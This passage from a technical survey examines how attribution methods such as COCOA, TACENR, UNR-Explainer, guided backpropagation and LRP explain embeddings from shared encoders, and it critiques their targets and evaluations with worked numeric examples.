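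g(x̃) = Σ_k z_k · z̃_k

This is the inner product of the two embeddings. It is also the agreement score from TAGE's training when every weight in the condition vector is 1.

The idea comes from classifiers. One could explain every class instead of only the top one by computing a map for each and adding the maps up, weighted by class probability. That would be slow with many classes, but most attribution methods are linear, so the map for a sum of outputs is the sum of their maps. A single run on the weighted sum of the outputs therefore gives the same result. Crabbé and van der Schaar apply this shortcut to embeddings, using each dimension's activation as its weight in place of a probability. They argue that an inactive dimension should contribute nothing and a strongly active one a lot.

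Some attribution methods give scores that add up to the model's output minus a constant. With this target, the scores add up to the squared length of the embedding minus a constant.

To check the scores, Crabbé and van der Schaar masked the most important features first and measured how far the embedding moved. They tested three encoders, one each for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small photographs, and in every case the embedding moved much further than when they masked random features. This confirms that high-scoring features move the embedding, which is close to what the target was built to measure.

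They then compared four encoders for handwritten digits. One had learned to reconstruct images, one to denoise them and one to fill in missing parts, and the fourth came from a classifier. The correlations between their maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, about the same as the correlation Crabbé and van der Schaar cite between where two people look in the same picture. The classifier's maps were no more unusual than the others. Their correlations with the other three encoders' maps were 0.44, 0.40 and 0.32, and the correlations among those three were 0.39, 0.31 and 0.32.

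Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that different training tasks produce encoders that attend to different parts of the image. This may be right, but they do not report a baseline correlation between two encoders trained on the same task from different random starting points. If that were also about 0.4, as it is for encoders trained on different tasks, the training task would explain very little of the difference.

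### One map for each dimension

Bertolini and colleagues compute a map for every embedding dimension and merge the maps, without comparing embeddings. The merging rule they suggest depends on the purpose. They suggest combining absolute values with variance to find the features that dominate the embedding, and using absolute values throughout to find features that the embedding misses. They suggest the plain average when someone will later combine the maps with a downstream task and needs the signs.

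Their main test was whether the merged maps reflect how much an encoder has learned. They compared the map for a real image with the map for pure noise and called the average difference the noise score. They then took a trained ResNet-18, replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random numbers, and compared the noise score with the accuracy of the damaged network. The rank correlation was 0.91, but it rests on only a dozen networks, all but three of which had accuracy below 5%. The intact network had an accuracy of 74.2%, and the two least damaged had 63.7% and 30.0%. The noise score can therefore distinguish a working encoder from a broken one, but it doesn't show whether the merged map is right for any particular task.

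A user could also skip the merging and look at one dimension at a time, but this works poorly even for encoders trained to make each dimension represent a separate property. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 such encoders on digits and 120 on simple shapes, with three strengths of separation. Stronger separation did not consistently make the dimensions' maps less alike. As separation grew, the correlation between maps fell slightly on digits (a rank correlation of −0.15) and rose on shapes (0.43). They suggest this is because an encoder can use the same pixels to detect different properties, as when it uses a square's edges to detect both its position and its size.

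### The target hidden in a similarity score

None of these methods takes a task as input, but each one's formula determines what quantity it explains. Using the label-free score amounts to explaining a linear head whose weights are the embedding. For the encoder with three heads from the first section, the embedding at the input (1, 1, 1) is (3, 3). The label-free target is therefore 3z₁ + 3z₂, which equals 6x₁ + 6x₂ + 6x₃, so x₁, x₂ and x₃ each score 6. Equal scores are wrong for all three heads, since each head ignores one of these inputs, but they would be right for a head that adds z₁ and z₂.

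RELAX has a different implicit target. Suppose its masks keep each of the three inputs with a probability of one half. Alone, x₂ gives the embedding (1, 1), which points in the same direction as (3, 3), while x₁ alone gives (2, 0), with a similarity of only 0.71. Averaged over all masks, the scores are 0.45 for x₁, 0.47 for x₂ and 0.45 for x₃, so x₂ ranks first. For the same encoder and the same input values, the inner product ranked all three equally, and measuring how far the embedding moves when each input is deleted put x₂ last.

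The hidden target also depends on arbitrary details of the encoder. Suppose an engineer doubles the encoder's second output and halves the weight that every head gives it. Every prediction and the correct explanation of every head stay the same. But the embedding is now (3, 6), the label-free target becomes 3z₁ + 12z₂ in terms of the old outputs, and the scores change from (6, 6, 6) to (6, 15, 24). Rotating the embedding space would not have changed the scores, because rotation preserves inner products and stretching does not.

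This objection has less force for image search. A search engine that ranks pictures by the inner product of their embeddings would also give different results after the stretch, so an explanation of those results should change too. Similarity is the task here, so the label-free target is the right one. The target is arbitrary only when it is used in place of heads that don't exist yet.

### A corpus and a foil

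If an explanation has a target anyway, the user may as well choose it. Gur, Ali and Wolf (2021), in *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*, tried a limited version of this. To explain a network trained without labels, they found the nearest neighbour of the image being explained and subtracted the network's outputs for that neighbour, to emphasise what set the first image apart. This helped only a little. On a test that removes the least relevant pixels first, where a higher score is better, subtracting the neighbour's outputs raised the score from 36.9 to 37.8 for one network and from 37.0 to 38.1 for another. Adding them instead gave 37.4 and 37.9, so much of the small gain didn't come from the contrast.

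Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, let the user pick the comparison. In their method, COCOA, the user supplies a corpus, which is a set of examples of whatever the question is about, and a foil, which is a set of examples to contrast it with. For a corpus of n examples and a foil of m, the target is

γ(x) = (1/n) Σ_c s(x, c) − (1/m) Σ_v s(x, v)

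where s is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two inputs, c runs over the corpus and v over the foil. Any method that can explain a single output can explain γ. With pictures of cats as the corpus and random pictures as the foil, the map for a photograph shows which pixels make its embedding more like that of a cat than like that of an average picture.

Lin and colleagues prove that if every embedding is scaled to length 1, γ is the inner product of the input's embedding with a fixed vector d, the average corpus embedding minus the average foil embedding. So d acts as the weights of a linear head, and the user has built a small classifier out of examples. It scores an input by whether it lies closer to the average of the corpus or of the foil.

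In the three-head example, suppose the corpus contains only the input (1, 0, 0) and the foil only (0, 0, 1). Their embeddings are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which normalize to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so d is (1, −1), the gradient of head C. At the input (1, 1, 1), setting x₁ to zero lowers γ by 0.63, setting x₂ to zero leaves it unchanged, and setting x₃ to zero raises it by 0.63. These are C's attributions scaled down, including the negative attribution for x₃, which TAGE's condition vector can't represent.

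Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, so γ can't represent a head such as A, which depends on the size of z₁, not its share of the whole. A plain inner product with the corpus alone recovers A. The difference seems small in practice. When Lin and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with inner products, COCOA's scores in the next test changed by less than 0.01 for images from the corpus class.

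### Tests against label-free explanations

Lin and colleagues tested COCOA on SimCLR, on SimSiam (another encoder trained without labels), and on the embeddings of a classifier that separates normal from abnormal X-rays. Each corpus had 100 images of one class, and each foil had 1,500 random training images. They scored the maps by insertion and deletion, using the probability a classifier on top of the embeddings gave to the corpus class. For SimCLR and SimSiam, this classifier was a linear head fitted after the encoder was trained. COCOA had no access to the classifier, so the evaluation tests whether a set of examples can replace it.

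The table gives the insertion score (higher is better) followed by the deletion score (lower is better), with RISE as the attribution method.

| Target | SimSiam, image from the corpus class | SimSiam, image from another class | X-rays, image from the corpus class | X-rays, image from another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own embedding (label-free) | 0.630 / 0.283 | 0.039 / 0.080 | 0.704 / 0.600 | 0.330 / 0.433 |
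| Own embedding minus foil | 0.632 / 0.279 | 0.040 / 0.081 | 0.730 / 0.534 | 0.307 / 0.472 |
| Corpus only | 0.588 / 0.314 | 0.086 / 0.043 | 0.701 / 0.617 | 0.497 / 0.269 |
| Corpus minus foil (COCOA) | 0.663 / 0.256 | 0.107 / 0.031 | 0.840 / 0.415 | 0.590 / 0.181 |
| Random map | 0.329 / 0.329 | 0.070 / 0.070 | 0.624 / 0.629 | 0.406 / 0.407 |

COCOA is best in every column. Across all three encoders and three attribution methods, it beat the label-free target in 35 of 36 comparisons. The label-free target won only on insertion for SimSiam with Integrated Gradients, by 0.403 to 0.386. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes between a blurred image and the real one.

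When the image belongs to the corpus class, the label-free map is a decent explanation. Changes to a dog photograph that move its embedding mostly also affect the probability of "dog", so the condition adds little. A corpus without a foil does no better than the label-free target in these columns, and the gain comes from using the corpus and foil together.

When an image belongs to a different class from the target, the label-free map is worse than a random one. For example, if the target is "cat" and the photograph shows a dog, the map highlights the parts that make the picture a dog, and adding those parts first keeps the probability of "cat" low. Only the target changes in this comparison, so it serves as a wrong-condition test. On X-rays, the corpus alone raises the insertion score from 0.330 to 0.497, and adding the foil raises it to 0.590.

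The results for SimCLR on images from another class point the same way but say less, because the probabilities involved are all below 0.002.

COCOA received 100 images of the right class and the label-free target received none, so its lead measures how much it helps to know which class to explain. The comparison also omits explanations of the classifier's own output. When a classifier head exists, an attribution method can explain it directly, and users would want to know how much accuracy they lose by using examples instead.

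### Properties of the encoder and properties of a task

Defenders of unconditioned explanation could reply that it was never meant to answer the question used in these tests. RELAX is better suited to comparing encoders. In one photograph of a bird with a second, less conspicuous bird behind it, Wickstrøm and colleagues found that SimCLR, SwAV and an encoder trained with labels all responded to the bird in front, but SimCLR gave the second bird little weight and the other two gave it more. Someone choosing between encoders might want to know this before fitting any head, and a class label would not have helped them find it out.

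Such a map can mislead people about downstream tasks. Suppose an X-ray encoder has 100 dimensions with values near 3 and one with a value of 0.1, which responds only to a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its images. The label-free target gives that dimension a weight of 0.1, so the marker will hardly show on the map. But a head can give it a weight of 50, making the diagnosis depend on the hospital. A blank corner on an unconditioned map means that the marker barely moves the embedding, but later heads may still use it.

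The reverse error is also possible. A feature can change the embedding without affecting a particular head, as x₂ does with head C, so an auditor who sees a sensitive feature on an unconditioned map can't conclude that a given head uses it.

An unconditioned map is therefore reasonable evidence about the encoder but weak about its heads. It is most useful for heads when each input has one dominant object and the tasks are about that object, as with the corpus-class images in Lin and colleagues' tests.

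### Which examples to choose

Lin and colleagues tested COCOA with corpora of 1 to 200 images and found that a single image can work well and that results hardly change beyond 20. Varying the size of the foil from 100 to 5,000 images also made little difference.

This makes it possible to explain a class that no head covers yet, using a handful of photographs. The corpus can even be a single photograph. Lin and colleagues altered a photograph of an English springer spaniel in several ways and used the original as the corpus. COCOA marked the dog's face in the altered copies that the classifier still recognised, but marked the body in a rotated copy that the classifier took for a llama.

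These tests varied the number of examples but drew them at random from one class, so they don't show what happens when the examples are unrepresentative. The formula suggests that this matters. Lin and colleagues prove that the target for a corpus made up of several groups is the average of the groups' targets, weighted by group size. If 80 of 100 dog pictures show dogs on grass, similarity to dogs on grass makes up 80% of the corpus term. The foil removes the effect of grass only if grass is about as common in the foil as in the corpus, which won't be true of random pictures.

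The small example shows the same effect. Changing the corpus from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), which also contains x₂, makes d equal to (0.95, −0.68) and the attributions under a plain inner product equal to (1.90, 0.26, −1.37). x₂ gets credit only because it is present in the corpus and absent from the foil. A trained head might have learned from more varied data to ignore it.

Lin and colleagues name one fundamental limitation, that COCOA can't explain a corpus the encoder has learned nothing about. The average embeddings of corpus and foil then nearly coincide, so d consists mostly of chance differences between the two samples, but COCOA would still produce a map. A simple precaution would be to check that γ is higher for held-out corpus examples than for held-out foil examples.

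### Naming the target with a caption

For some encoders, a sentence can replace the examples. CLIP's image and text encoders are trained together so that a photograph and a fitting caption get similar embeddings. Lin and colleagues use the caption "This is a photo of a P" as the corpus, where P can be any word or phrase. The foil is the same caption with another word in place of P, or a set of captions, one for each of the other classes in a standard list of 100. They then use RISE to explain the photograph's similarity to the first caption minus its average similarity to the foil captions.

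With CLIP, this target is close to a real prediction. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with one caption per class, using each caption's embedding as the weights for that class. A caption therefore defines both a classification head and the target of the explanation. A new question doesn't require collecting images, fitting a classifier or retraining an explainer.

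In Lin and colleagues' examples, changing the word switches the map between highlighting a bicycle and highlighting a car in the same street scene. With the word "stripes", the map highlights the zebras in another photograph, so P can be a property as well as a kind of object. The label-free maps of the same photographs are mostly scattered. In a picture of a mountain under clouds, they give a mix of high and low scores to both the mountain and the clouds.

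These are a few chosen photographs without scores, and some are weaker evidence than they look. Lin and colleagues show that "mountain" with "clouds" as the foil marks the mountain, and that swapping the two words marks the clouds. But the swap only reverses the sign of γ, and RISE is linear in its target, so with the same masks the second map must be the first with its signs reversed, whatever the encoder has learned. The bicycle and the car are a fairer test, because each word has a long list of other classes as its foil and neither map determines the other. Repeating that comparison on a large set of photographs with two labelled objects would show how often the caption moves the map to the object it names.

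## TACENR: one graph method with and without task weights

In COCOA, the chosen examples set the target of an explanation. TACENR, Papanikou and Pitoura's method for graph nodes, also explains similarity between embeddings, but it represents a task as a set of weights on the embedding dimensions. These weights can come from a head or from the embeddings alone, so TACENR seems well suited to measuring what the task adds.

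### A linear model of similarity

To explain one node, TACENR first ranks the other nodes by how similar their embeddings are to that node's embedding. It keeps some of the most similar nodes (the affinity set) and some of the least similar (the divergence set), which together make up 10% of the graph. It then fits a linear regression that predicts each kept node's similarity from three kinds of feature:

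- attributes, such as the words that occur in a paper
- position in the graph, measured by how unevenly random walks from a node spread over the other nodes
- local structure, such as the number of links a node has, the number of triangles it belongs to and how densely its neighbours are linked

The regression coefficients are the explanation. A large coefficient for triangles means that triangles help predict which nodes have embeddings like this one.

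Papanikou and Pitoura tried this on BA-Shapes, an artificial graph with five-node "houses" attached to a random network. For nodes in the houses, the number of links and the number of triangles were among the most important features. For nodes in the random network, position mattered most. These results are sensible, but the encoder receives edges as input, not triangle counts, and nobody can delete a node's triangles without also changing its number of links. The coefficients show which features correlate with similarity, and the encoder may or may not compute those features.

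They also depend on the list of features. When Papanikou and Pitoura added the distance between two nodes to the list for Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, distance became one of the most influential features for every encoder. Presumably distance had mattered before, and the method had attributed its influence to other features.

On Cora, the sample is also too small for ordinary linear regression to determine the coefficients. The papers have 1,433 word attributes, but 10% of the graph is only about 270 nodes. With more coefficients than examples, many different sets of coefficients fit the sample equally well. Papanikou and Pitoura tried two standard remedies, ridge and lasso regression, but found that the errors were much the same and kept ordinary regression because it is simple to read. However, the user sees the coefficients, which can differ even when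 the errors are similar.

### Two kinds of weight

For embeddings z and z′ and one weight wₖ per dimension, the weighted cosine similarity is

s_w(z, z′) = Σₖ wₖ zₖ z′ₖ / ( √(Σₖ wₖ zₖ²) · √(Σₖ wₖ z′ₖ²) )

With equal weights, this is the ordinary cosine similarity. When a head is available, TACENR uses the positive part of the head's gradient as the weights, which is almost the same way Xie and colleagues compute the condition vector for TAGE. Negative weights could put a negative number under the square root in this formula.

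Without a head, the weight of a dimension is its variance across all nodes. This is a reasonable default because a dimension that hardly varies does little to separate one node from another. But it makes the result even more sensitive to the scale of each dimension than ordinary cosine similarity. Doubling one output of the encoder multiplies its contribution to the sums by sixteen instead of four, because the weight also quadruples.

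TACENR uses the task weights only to choose the comparison nodes, so they have less influence than the formula suggests. The regression predicts the unweighted similarity, because Papanikou and Pitoura found that the linear model fitted worse when predicting the weighted one.

Suppose the node to be explained has the embedding (1, 1) and a head gives the dimensions weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Two other nodes have the embeddings (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Their weighted similarities to the explained node are 0.88 and −0.61, so the first may join the affinity set and the second the divergence set. Their ordinary similarities are both 0.32, so the regression has to predict the same value for both. The head's weights affect which examples are chosen, but the regression targets provide no basis for treating the first dimension as more important than the second.

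If ordinary similarity were an exactly linear function of the features, and the sample were large enough to determine the coefficients, any choice of comparison nodes would give the same explanation. So the task can affect the explanation only when the linear model fits imperfectly or has too few examples. Both are probably true on Cora, but neither is a good reason for an explanation to depend on the task.

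### The ablation on Cora

Papanikou and Pitoura compared the linear model's error with and without weights on a random 10% of Cora's nodes. They used gradient weights for three networks trained to predict each paper's topic: a GCN, a GAT (which uses attention to decide how much each neighbour counts) and GraphSAGE (which combines a node's own features with a summary of its neighbours'). They used variance weights for five encoders trained without topics. Three of these used the same three architectures and learned to reconstruct the graph's links. The other two were node2vec, which learns from random walks, and role2vec, which learns the structural roles of nodes.

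| Weights | Encoder | Squared error, unweighted | Squared error, weighted | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | GCN | 0.113 | 0.102 | 9.1% | < 0.0001 |
| Gradient | GAT | 0.112 | 0.102 | 8.7% | < 0.0001 |
| Gradient | GraphSAGE | 0.008 | 0.006 | 24.7% | < 0.0001 |
| Variance | node2vec | 0.053 | 0.052 | 2.1% | 0.11 |
| Variance | role2vec | 0.061 | 0.060 | 1.6% | 0.02 |
| Variance | GCN | 0.073 | 0.066 | 9.6% | < 0.0001 |
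| Variance | GAT | 0.048 | 0.046 | 3.0% | 0.24 |
| Variance | GraphSAGE | 0.071 | 0.070 | 1.1% | 0.60 |

Gradient weights gave a significant improvement for all three networks, and variance weights for two of five encoders. This is not enough to conclude that knowing the task helps more than knowing the variance, because the two halves of the table use differently trained encoders. They may also use different mixtures of comparison nodes, since 80% similar nodes worked best for the networks trained on topics and 20% for the others. A fair comparison would apply both kinds of weight to one encoder. The GCN comes closest to this, and its two reductions are nearly equal.

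The more basic problem is that the error measures how well a linear model predicts similarity, and similarity isn't the task. The error can also fall because the weights select nodes whose similarities vary less, even if the features explain similarity no better. Smaller variation may also be why the unweighted error is 0.008 for GraphSAGE and 0.113 for the GCN, since it seems unlikely that a linear model explains GraphSAGE fourteen times better. The share of the variation in similarity that the linear model explains would be a more useful measure.

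Other parts of the set-up may also matter more than the weights. Papanikou and Pitoura tested a second kind of task weight, Fisher weights, which favour dimensions that differ between classes and vary little within them. Fisher weights produced no significant reduction in squared error on Cora. In that test the GAT's error without any weights was 0.222, twice the 0.112 in the gradient test. That difference, perhaps due to the sampled nodes or a retrained network, is about ten times the change the gradient weights made. The p-values come from paired tests over nodes, so they don't account for this kind of variation.

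On three other datasets, gradient weights lowered the squared error in eight of nine cases, by between 1.4% and 44%. The exception was the GCN on PubMed, a larger citation network, where the error rose from 0.118 to 0.123, though the paper's table lists this as an improvement of 0. Variance weights were weak on Cora but did much better on some of these datasets, reducing the error on the protein data by 33% for the GCN and 40% for GraphSAGE. So a method without a task can gain a good deal from ignoring dimensions that barely vary.

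None of these numbers measures whether the weights make an explanation more faithful to a head. Testing that would require comparing the fidelity of TACENR's explanations with and without the weights. A wrong-condition test would also need an encoder with several heads, such as one for the protein data.

### Against explainers built for one task

Papanikou and Pitoura ran a deletion test when they compared TACENR's supervised variant with four explainers made for a single task. They restricted TACENR to node attributes to make the comparison fair.

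The comparison includes GNNExplainer and three other explainers, all of which work quite differently. *GraphLIME* (2020) samples the nodes within a few steps of the one being explained and selects the attributes on which the classifier's output depends most strongly, leaving out redundant ones. It can score attributes but not nodes, a limitation that *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (2023) tries to remove. GraphSVX estimates Shapley values. *COMBINEX* (2025), which Papanikou and Pitoura spell COMPINEX, searches for combined changes to edges and attributes that would alter the prediction.

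On 200 sampled nodes, Papanikou and Pitoura removed attributes in order of importance and tracked the average cumulative fall in the predicted class's probability. TACENR had the highest curve in most cases, often level with GNNExplainer or GraphSVX. COMBINEX often did worse, probably because it assigns some importance to edges, which this test ignores. On most datasets, all the methods beat a random order. On the protein data they were only slightly better than random, and for the GAT no method was clearly better. The curves support the abstract's claim that TACENR is comparable to task-specific methods, but not the conclusion's claim that it consistently outperforms them.

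A comparable result is still good for a method that never fits the head's output. But the networks tested had learned their embeddings from the same labels the test uses. Papanikou and Pitoura observe that such embeddings form tight clusters by label, so a node's nearest neighbours mostly share its class even under ordinary similarity. Explaining similarity is then already close to explaining the class, with or without gradient weights. The comparison doesn't include an encoder trained without labels and shared by many heads, which would not have this advantage.

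The second test added random attributes to the data (ten per node on the citation networks and three on the protein data), retrained the models and counted how many of the random attributes each explainer selected. TACENR and COMBINEX selected the fewest, usually almost none.

This test is easy to pass. Ten of the 1,443 attributes on Cora are random, so a list of ten attributes picked blindly would contain 0.07 of them on average. A count near zero therefore shows only that an explainer doesn't favour noise, and the explainers with higher counts did worse than blind guessing. The test also assumes that the network ignores the random attributes. On the protein data, the GCN's test accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.70 after they were added, so it may well have been using them, in which case an explainer that marked them would have been right.

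### UNR-Explainer

A node's place among its neighbours can also be explained without a linear model and without any weights. Kang, Han and Park (2024), in *UNR-Explainer*, look for the smallest set of edges whose removal gives a node different neighbours in the embedding space. They define the importance of a set of edges as

Importance = (number of the k nearest neighbours that drop out) / k

where k is 5 in most of their experiments. If a node's nearest neighbours are a, b, c, d and e, and after the removal they are a, b, f, g and h, the importance is 3/5. The distance is Euclidean, so every dimension counts equally.

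UNR-Explainer can't try every set of edges because there are far too many, so it starts at the node and adds one edge at a time, favouring additions that have led to high importance before but sometimes trying others. At each step it jumps back to the starting node with probability 0.2, which keeps the set from becoming one long path. It stops when all k neighbours have changed or after 1,000 rounds, and returns the smallest of the best sets it has found.

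The table gives the average importance, followed by the average number of edges removed.

| Method | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNR-Explainer | 0.960 / 3.8 | 0.910 / 2.8 | 0.903 / 3.7 |
| One or two random edges at the node | 0.659 / 2.0 | 0.714 / 1.6 | 0.724 / 1.5 |
| TAGE without a head | 0.482 / 5.4 | 0.487 / 3.7 | 0.268 / 11.8 |

TAGE does worse than random edges here, but this is weak evidence about how well it works when used as Xie and colleagues intended. Kang and colleagues left out the stage that computes a condition vector from a head. TAGE also learns to keep edges that preserve the embedding, while UNR-Explainer searches directly for a high score on the measure in the table.

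Removing two random edges replaces two thirds of a Cora paper's nearest neighbours, so the neighbourhood is easily disturbed. In a crowded part of the embedding space, a tiny movement can replace all five neighbours with five almost identical ones, and a head's output would hardly change.

Kang and colleagues' own tests suggest that an edge's importance depends on the downstream task, and that an edge can matter a great deal to a node's neighbourhood but very little to a prediction made from it. On Cora, removing the edges UNR-Explainer found reduced the share of a paper's 20 original neighbours that belonged to its cluster from 0.866 to 0.315. But their measure of how much the removal changes link predictions, which they make from the five nearest neighbours, was only 0.051. That was the highest score of any method, but it is small given that the removal replaces 96% of those neighbours.

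One could easily add gradient weights to UNR-Explainer by weighting the distance by a head's gradient and leaving the search unchanged. The search would then optimise a quantity that depends on the task, unlike TACENR's regression.

A user can also narrow the question by naming a second node. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* (Daza, 2024) explains why two particular nodes have similar embeddings, and compares gradient methods with methods based on mutual information. With gradient methods, keeping or removing the marked inputs changed the similarity in the predicted direction, even when the explanations were small. The mutual information methods lacked these properties.

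## Targets that are ignored or badly defined

A trained explainer can learn to ignore its condition, as Dabkowski and Gal's network did with the class selector. Some attribution methods that involve no training also produce almost the same map for every target. Like the gradient methods in the first section, they work backwards through the network from the score of a chosen class, but they replace the chain rule with their own rules. Their maps lack the noise of plain gradient maps and often look like a sketch of the main object.

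### Guided backpropagation

Most image networks apply a ReLU after each layer, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. On the way back, an ordinary gradient passes through a unit only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also drops the gradient wherever it is negative. If y is the value that enters the ReLU and R is the gradient that arrives from above, the method passes on

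T = R if y > 0 and R > 0, and T = 0 otherwise

TAGE also drops negative gradients, which makes head C look like head A in the three-head example. It drops them only once, at the embedding, whereas guided backpropagation drops them at every ReLU.

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analyzed a small, untrained convolutional network with random weights. They argued that guided backpropagation on this network approximately returns the input image, whichever class the user selects.

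In a random network, the filters that respond to a small patch of the image all point partly in the patch's direction, and their other components are random. Adding these filters with positive weights cancels the random components, so the sum resembles the patch. Guided backpropagation does this at every patch because it discards negative weights. The selected class determines which positive weights go into the sum, but with enough filters the result is much the same for any class. An ordinary gradient keeps weights of both signs, so the filters cancel altogether and the map is noise, as it should be for a random network.

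In a trained network, the method recovers only part of the image. The trained filters respond to edges and other patterns, so patches without such patterns drop out of the map. This selection happens in the convolutional layers, before the network separates the classes. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into the convolutional layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, and left the later layers random. The map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map hardly changed.

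### The rank-one argument

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the class score as a quantity of relevance and distributes it downwards, layer by layer. Under its positive-relevance rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a unit, they receive 75%, 25% and nothing. In general, input j of unit i receives the share

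[wᵢⱼhⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [wᵢₖhₖ]⁺

where h is the input's activation, w is the weight, and [ ]⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. Two other methods, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation, use the same rule.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, explain why this rule loses the class. Applied to a shared encoder, their argument has five steps:

1. For a given input, distributing relevance through one layer means multiplying by a matrix Z. Its entries are shares, so none is negative.
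2. The map for a head is Z₁Z₂…Zₙv, where v is the relevance that the head assigns to each embedding dimension. The matrices belong to the encoder and are the same for every head.
3. The columns of Z₁Z₂ are mixtures of the columns of Z₁ with non-negative weights. Geometrically, the columns of Z₁ span a cone, and those of the product lie inside it.
4. Each further matrix narrows the cone. In the limit all columns point along one vector c, and the product is cγᵀ, a matrix of rank one.
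5. The map is then cγᵀv, which equals (γ·v)c. Since γ·v is a single number, the head changes the scale of the map and not its pattern. Normalising the map for display removes the scale as well.

We can see the cone shrink with three small matrices. Let Z₁ have the rows (0.8, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6), Z₂ the rows (0.6, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.7), and Z₃ the rows (0.7, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.5). One head uses only the first embedding dimension, so v = (1, 0), and another uses only the second, so v = (0, 1). Multiplying the matrix product by either v picks out one of its columns.

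| Encoder layers | Product | Map for the first head | Map for the second head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z₁ | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | Z₁Z₂ | (0.64, 0.36) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | Z₁Z₂Z₃ | (0.604, 0.396) | (0.580, 0.420) |

With one layer, the heads disagree about which input matters more. With three, both give the first input about 60% of the relevance.

Negative entries can keep the maps distinct, but they don't guarantee it. If the top right entry of each matrix is negative, the product of all three has the columns (0.07, 0.36) and (−0.42, 0), which are nearly perpendicular. If the bottom left entries are negative as well, the columns are (0.604, −0.396) and (−0.580, 0.420), which are almost the same pattern with the signs reversed.

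The theorem applies to infinitely long matrix products, and it requires the matrices to converge to a limit that has no zero column and no two perpendicular columns. Real networks have finitely many layers, but in simulations by Sixt and colleagues, products of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast. Convolutional layers converge more slowly because each one spreads relevance only to nearby positions, so some information about location lasts longer.

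### Replacing the later layers with random ones

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and a ResNet-50. They compared the map for the true class with the map for a random class using SSIM, an image similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. Methods that converge towards rank one scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" had an L1 distance of 0.000371 after both were scaled to the range 0 to 1.

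They also repeated a test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer, and checks whether the map changes. Randomising only the last layer leaves the encoder intact but gives it a different, useless head. If the map stays the same, it can't contain much information about the head. The same methods failed, with an SSIM near 1 even after some of the convolutional layers were randomised.

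Guided backpropagation also failed, but the matrix argument doesn't cover it because the method's extra ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear. DeepLIFT was the only modified method to pass. It compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, such as a blurred image, and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged as well, which is good evidence that they had found the cause.

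They suggest that the failure went largely unnoticed because the usual test photographs contain one class of object and nobody knows the correct map. The failure may be harmless for some uses. They mention brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where the disease affects the whole brain and local features are enough to predict it.

### Repairs

One fix is to subtract what the classes have in common. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) proposes contrastive LRP, which normalises the map for the chosen class and subtracts a normalised map for all the other classes. In the three-layer example, this leaves (0.024, −0.024) for the first head and (−0.024, 0.024) for the second. This restores the order that the one-layer maps had, but it relies on a difference of only 2.4 percentage points.

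Normalised maps over two inputs can differ in only one way. In a large encoder, the differences between maps may also converge to a common pattern, because the second strongest component of the matrix product persists longer than the weaker ones. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the subtraction does not solve the underlying problem. It can also introduce errors. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives the example of a small network in which the penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of an important unit, so the method credits the wrong input.

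In a more recent version, *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) studies a network that predicts the activity of DNA in different cell types. The paper takes each unit's relevance for one cell type and subtracts the unit's mean relevance over all cell types, because some DNA patterns are active in every cell type and so carry no information about how the cell types differ.

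Other repairs change the rules in the upper layers. Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation introduces negative values only in the last layer. In a model with a shared encoder, that layer is part of the head, so the vectors that enter the encoder differ more, but the encoder's matrices still make them converge towards one pattern. A composite form of LRP allows negative relevance in all the final dense layers. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that changing the class then changed how strongly each region was highlighted, but not the details within it. On ResNet-50, the composite form did not prevent the convergence.

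Keeping negative relevance in every layer works only if the rule gives it enough weight. The most common LRP setting, which multiplies positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1, still converged. With weights of 5 and 4, the method converged less on VGG-16, but the maps were noisy. The rule that treats both signs alike avoids the problem, but in a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling it equals the gradient multiplied by the input.

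### Later findings

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found the same division. Explanations from DeepLIFT and from methods that leave gradients unmodified changed when the model's weights were randomized.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports a more favourable result for guided backpropagation. It trains one network to predict the shape and another to predict the digit in images that contain both. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient. But because the networks were separate, the convolutional layers of the one that only has to recognise digits can stop responding to the shape, and the guided backpropagation map will then leave the shape out. A shared encoder has to retain information about both objects, so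 guided backpropagation could pass this test and still fail to distinguish between two heads on one encoder.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the modified maps show the input information a network uses and are not scores of the inputs. Even if this is right, a user who wants to rank the inputs for one head needs scores.

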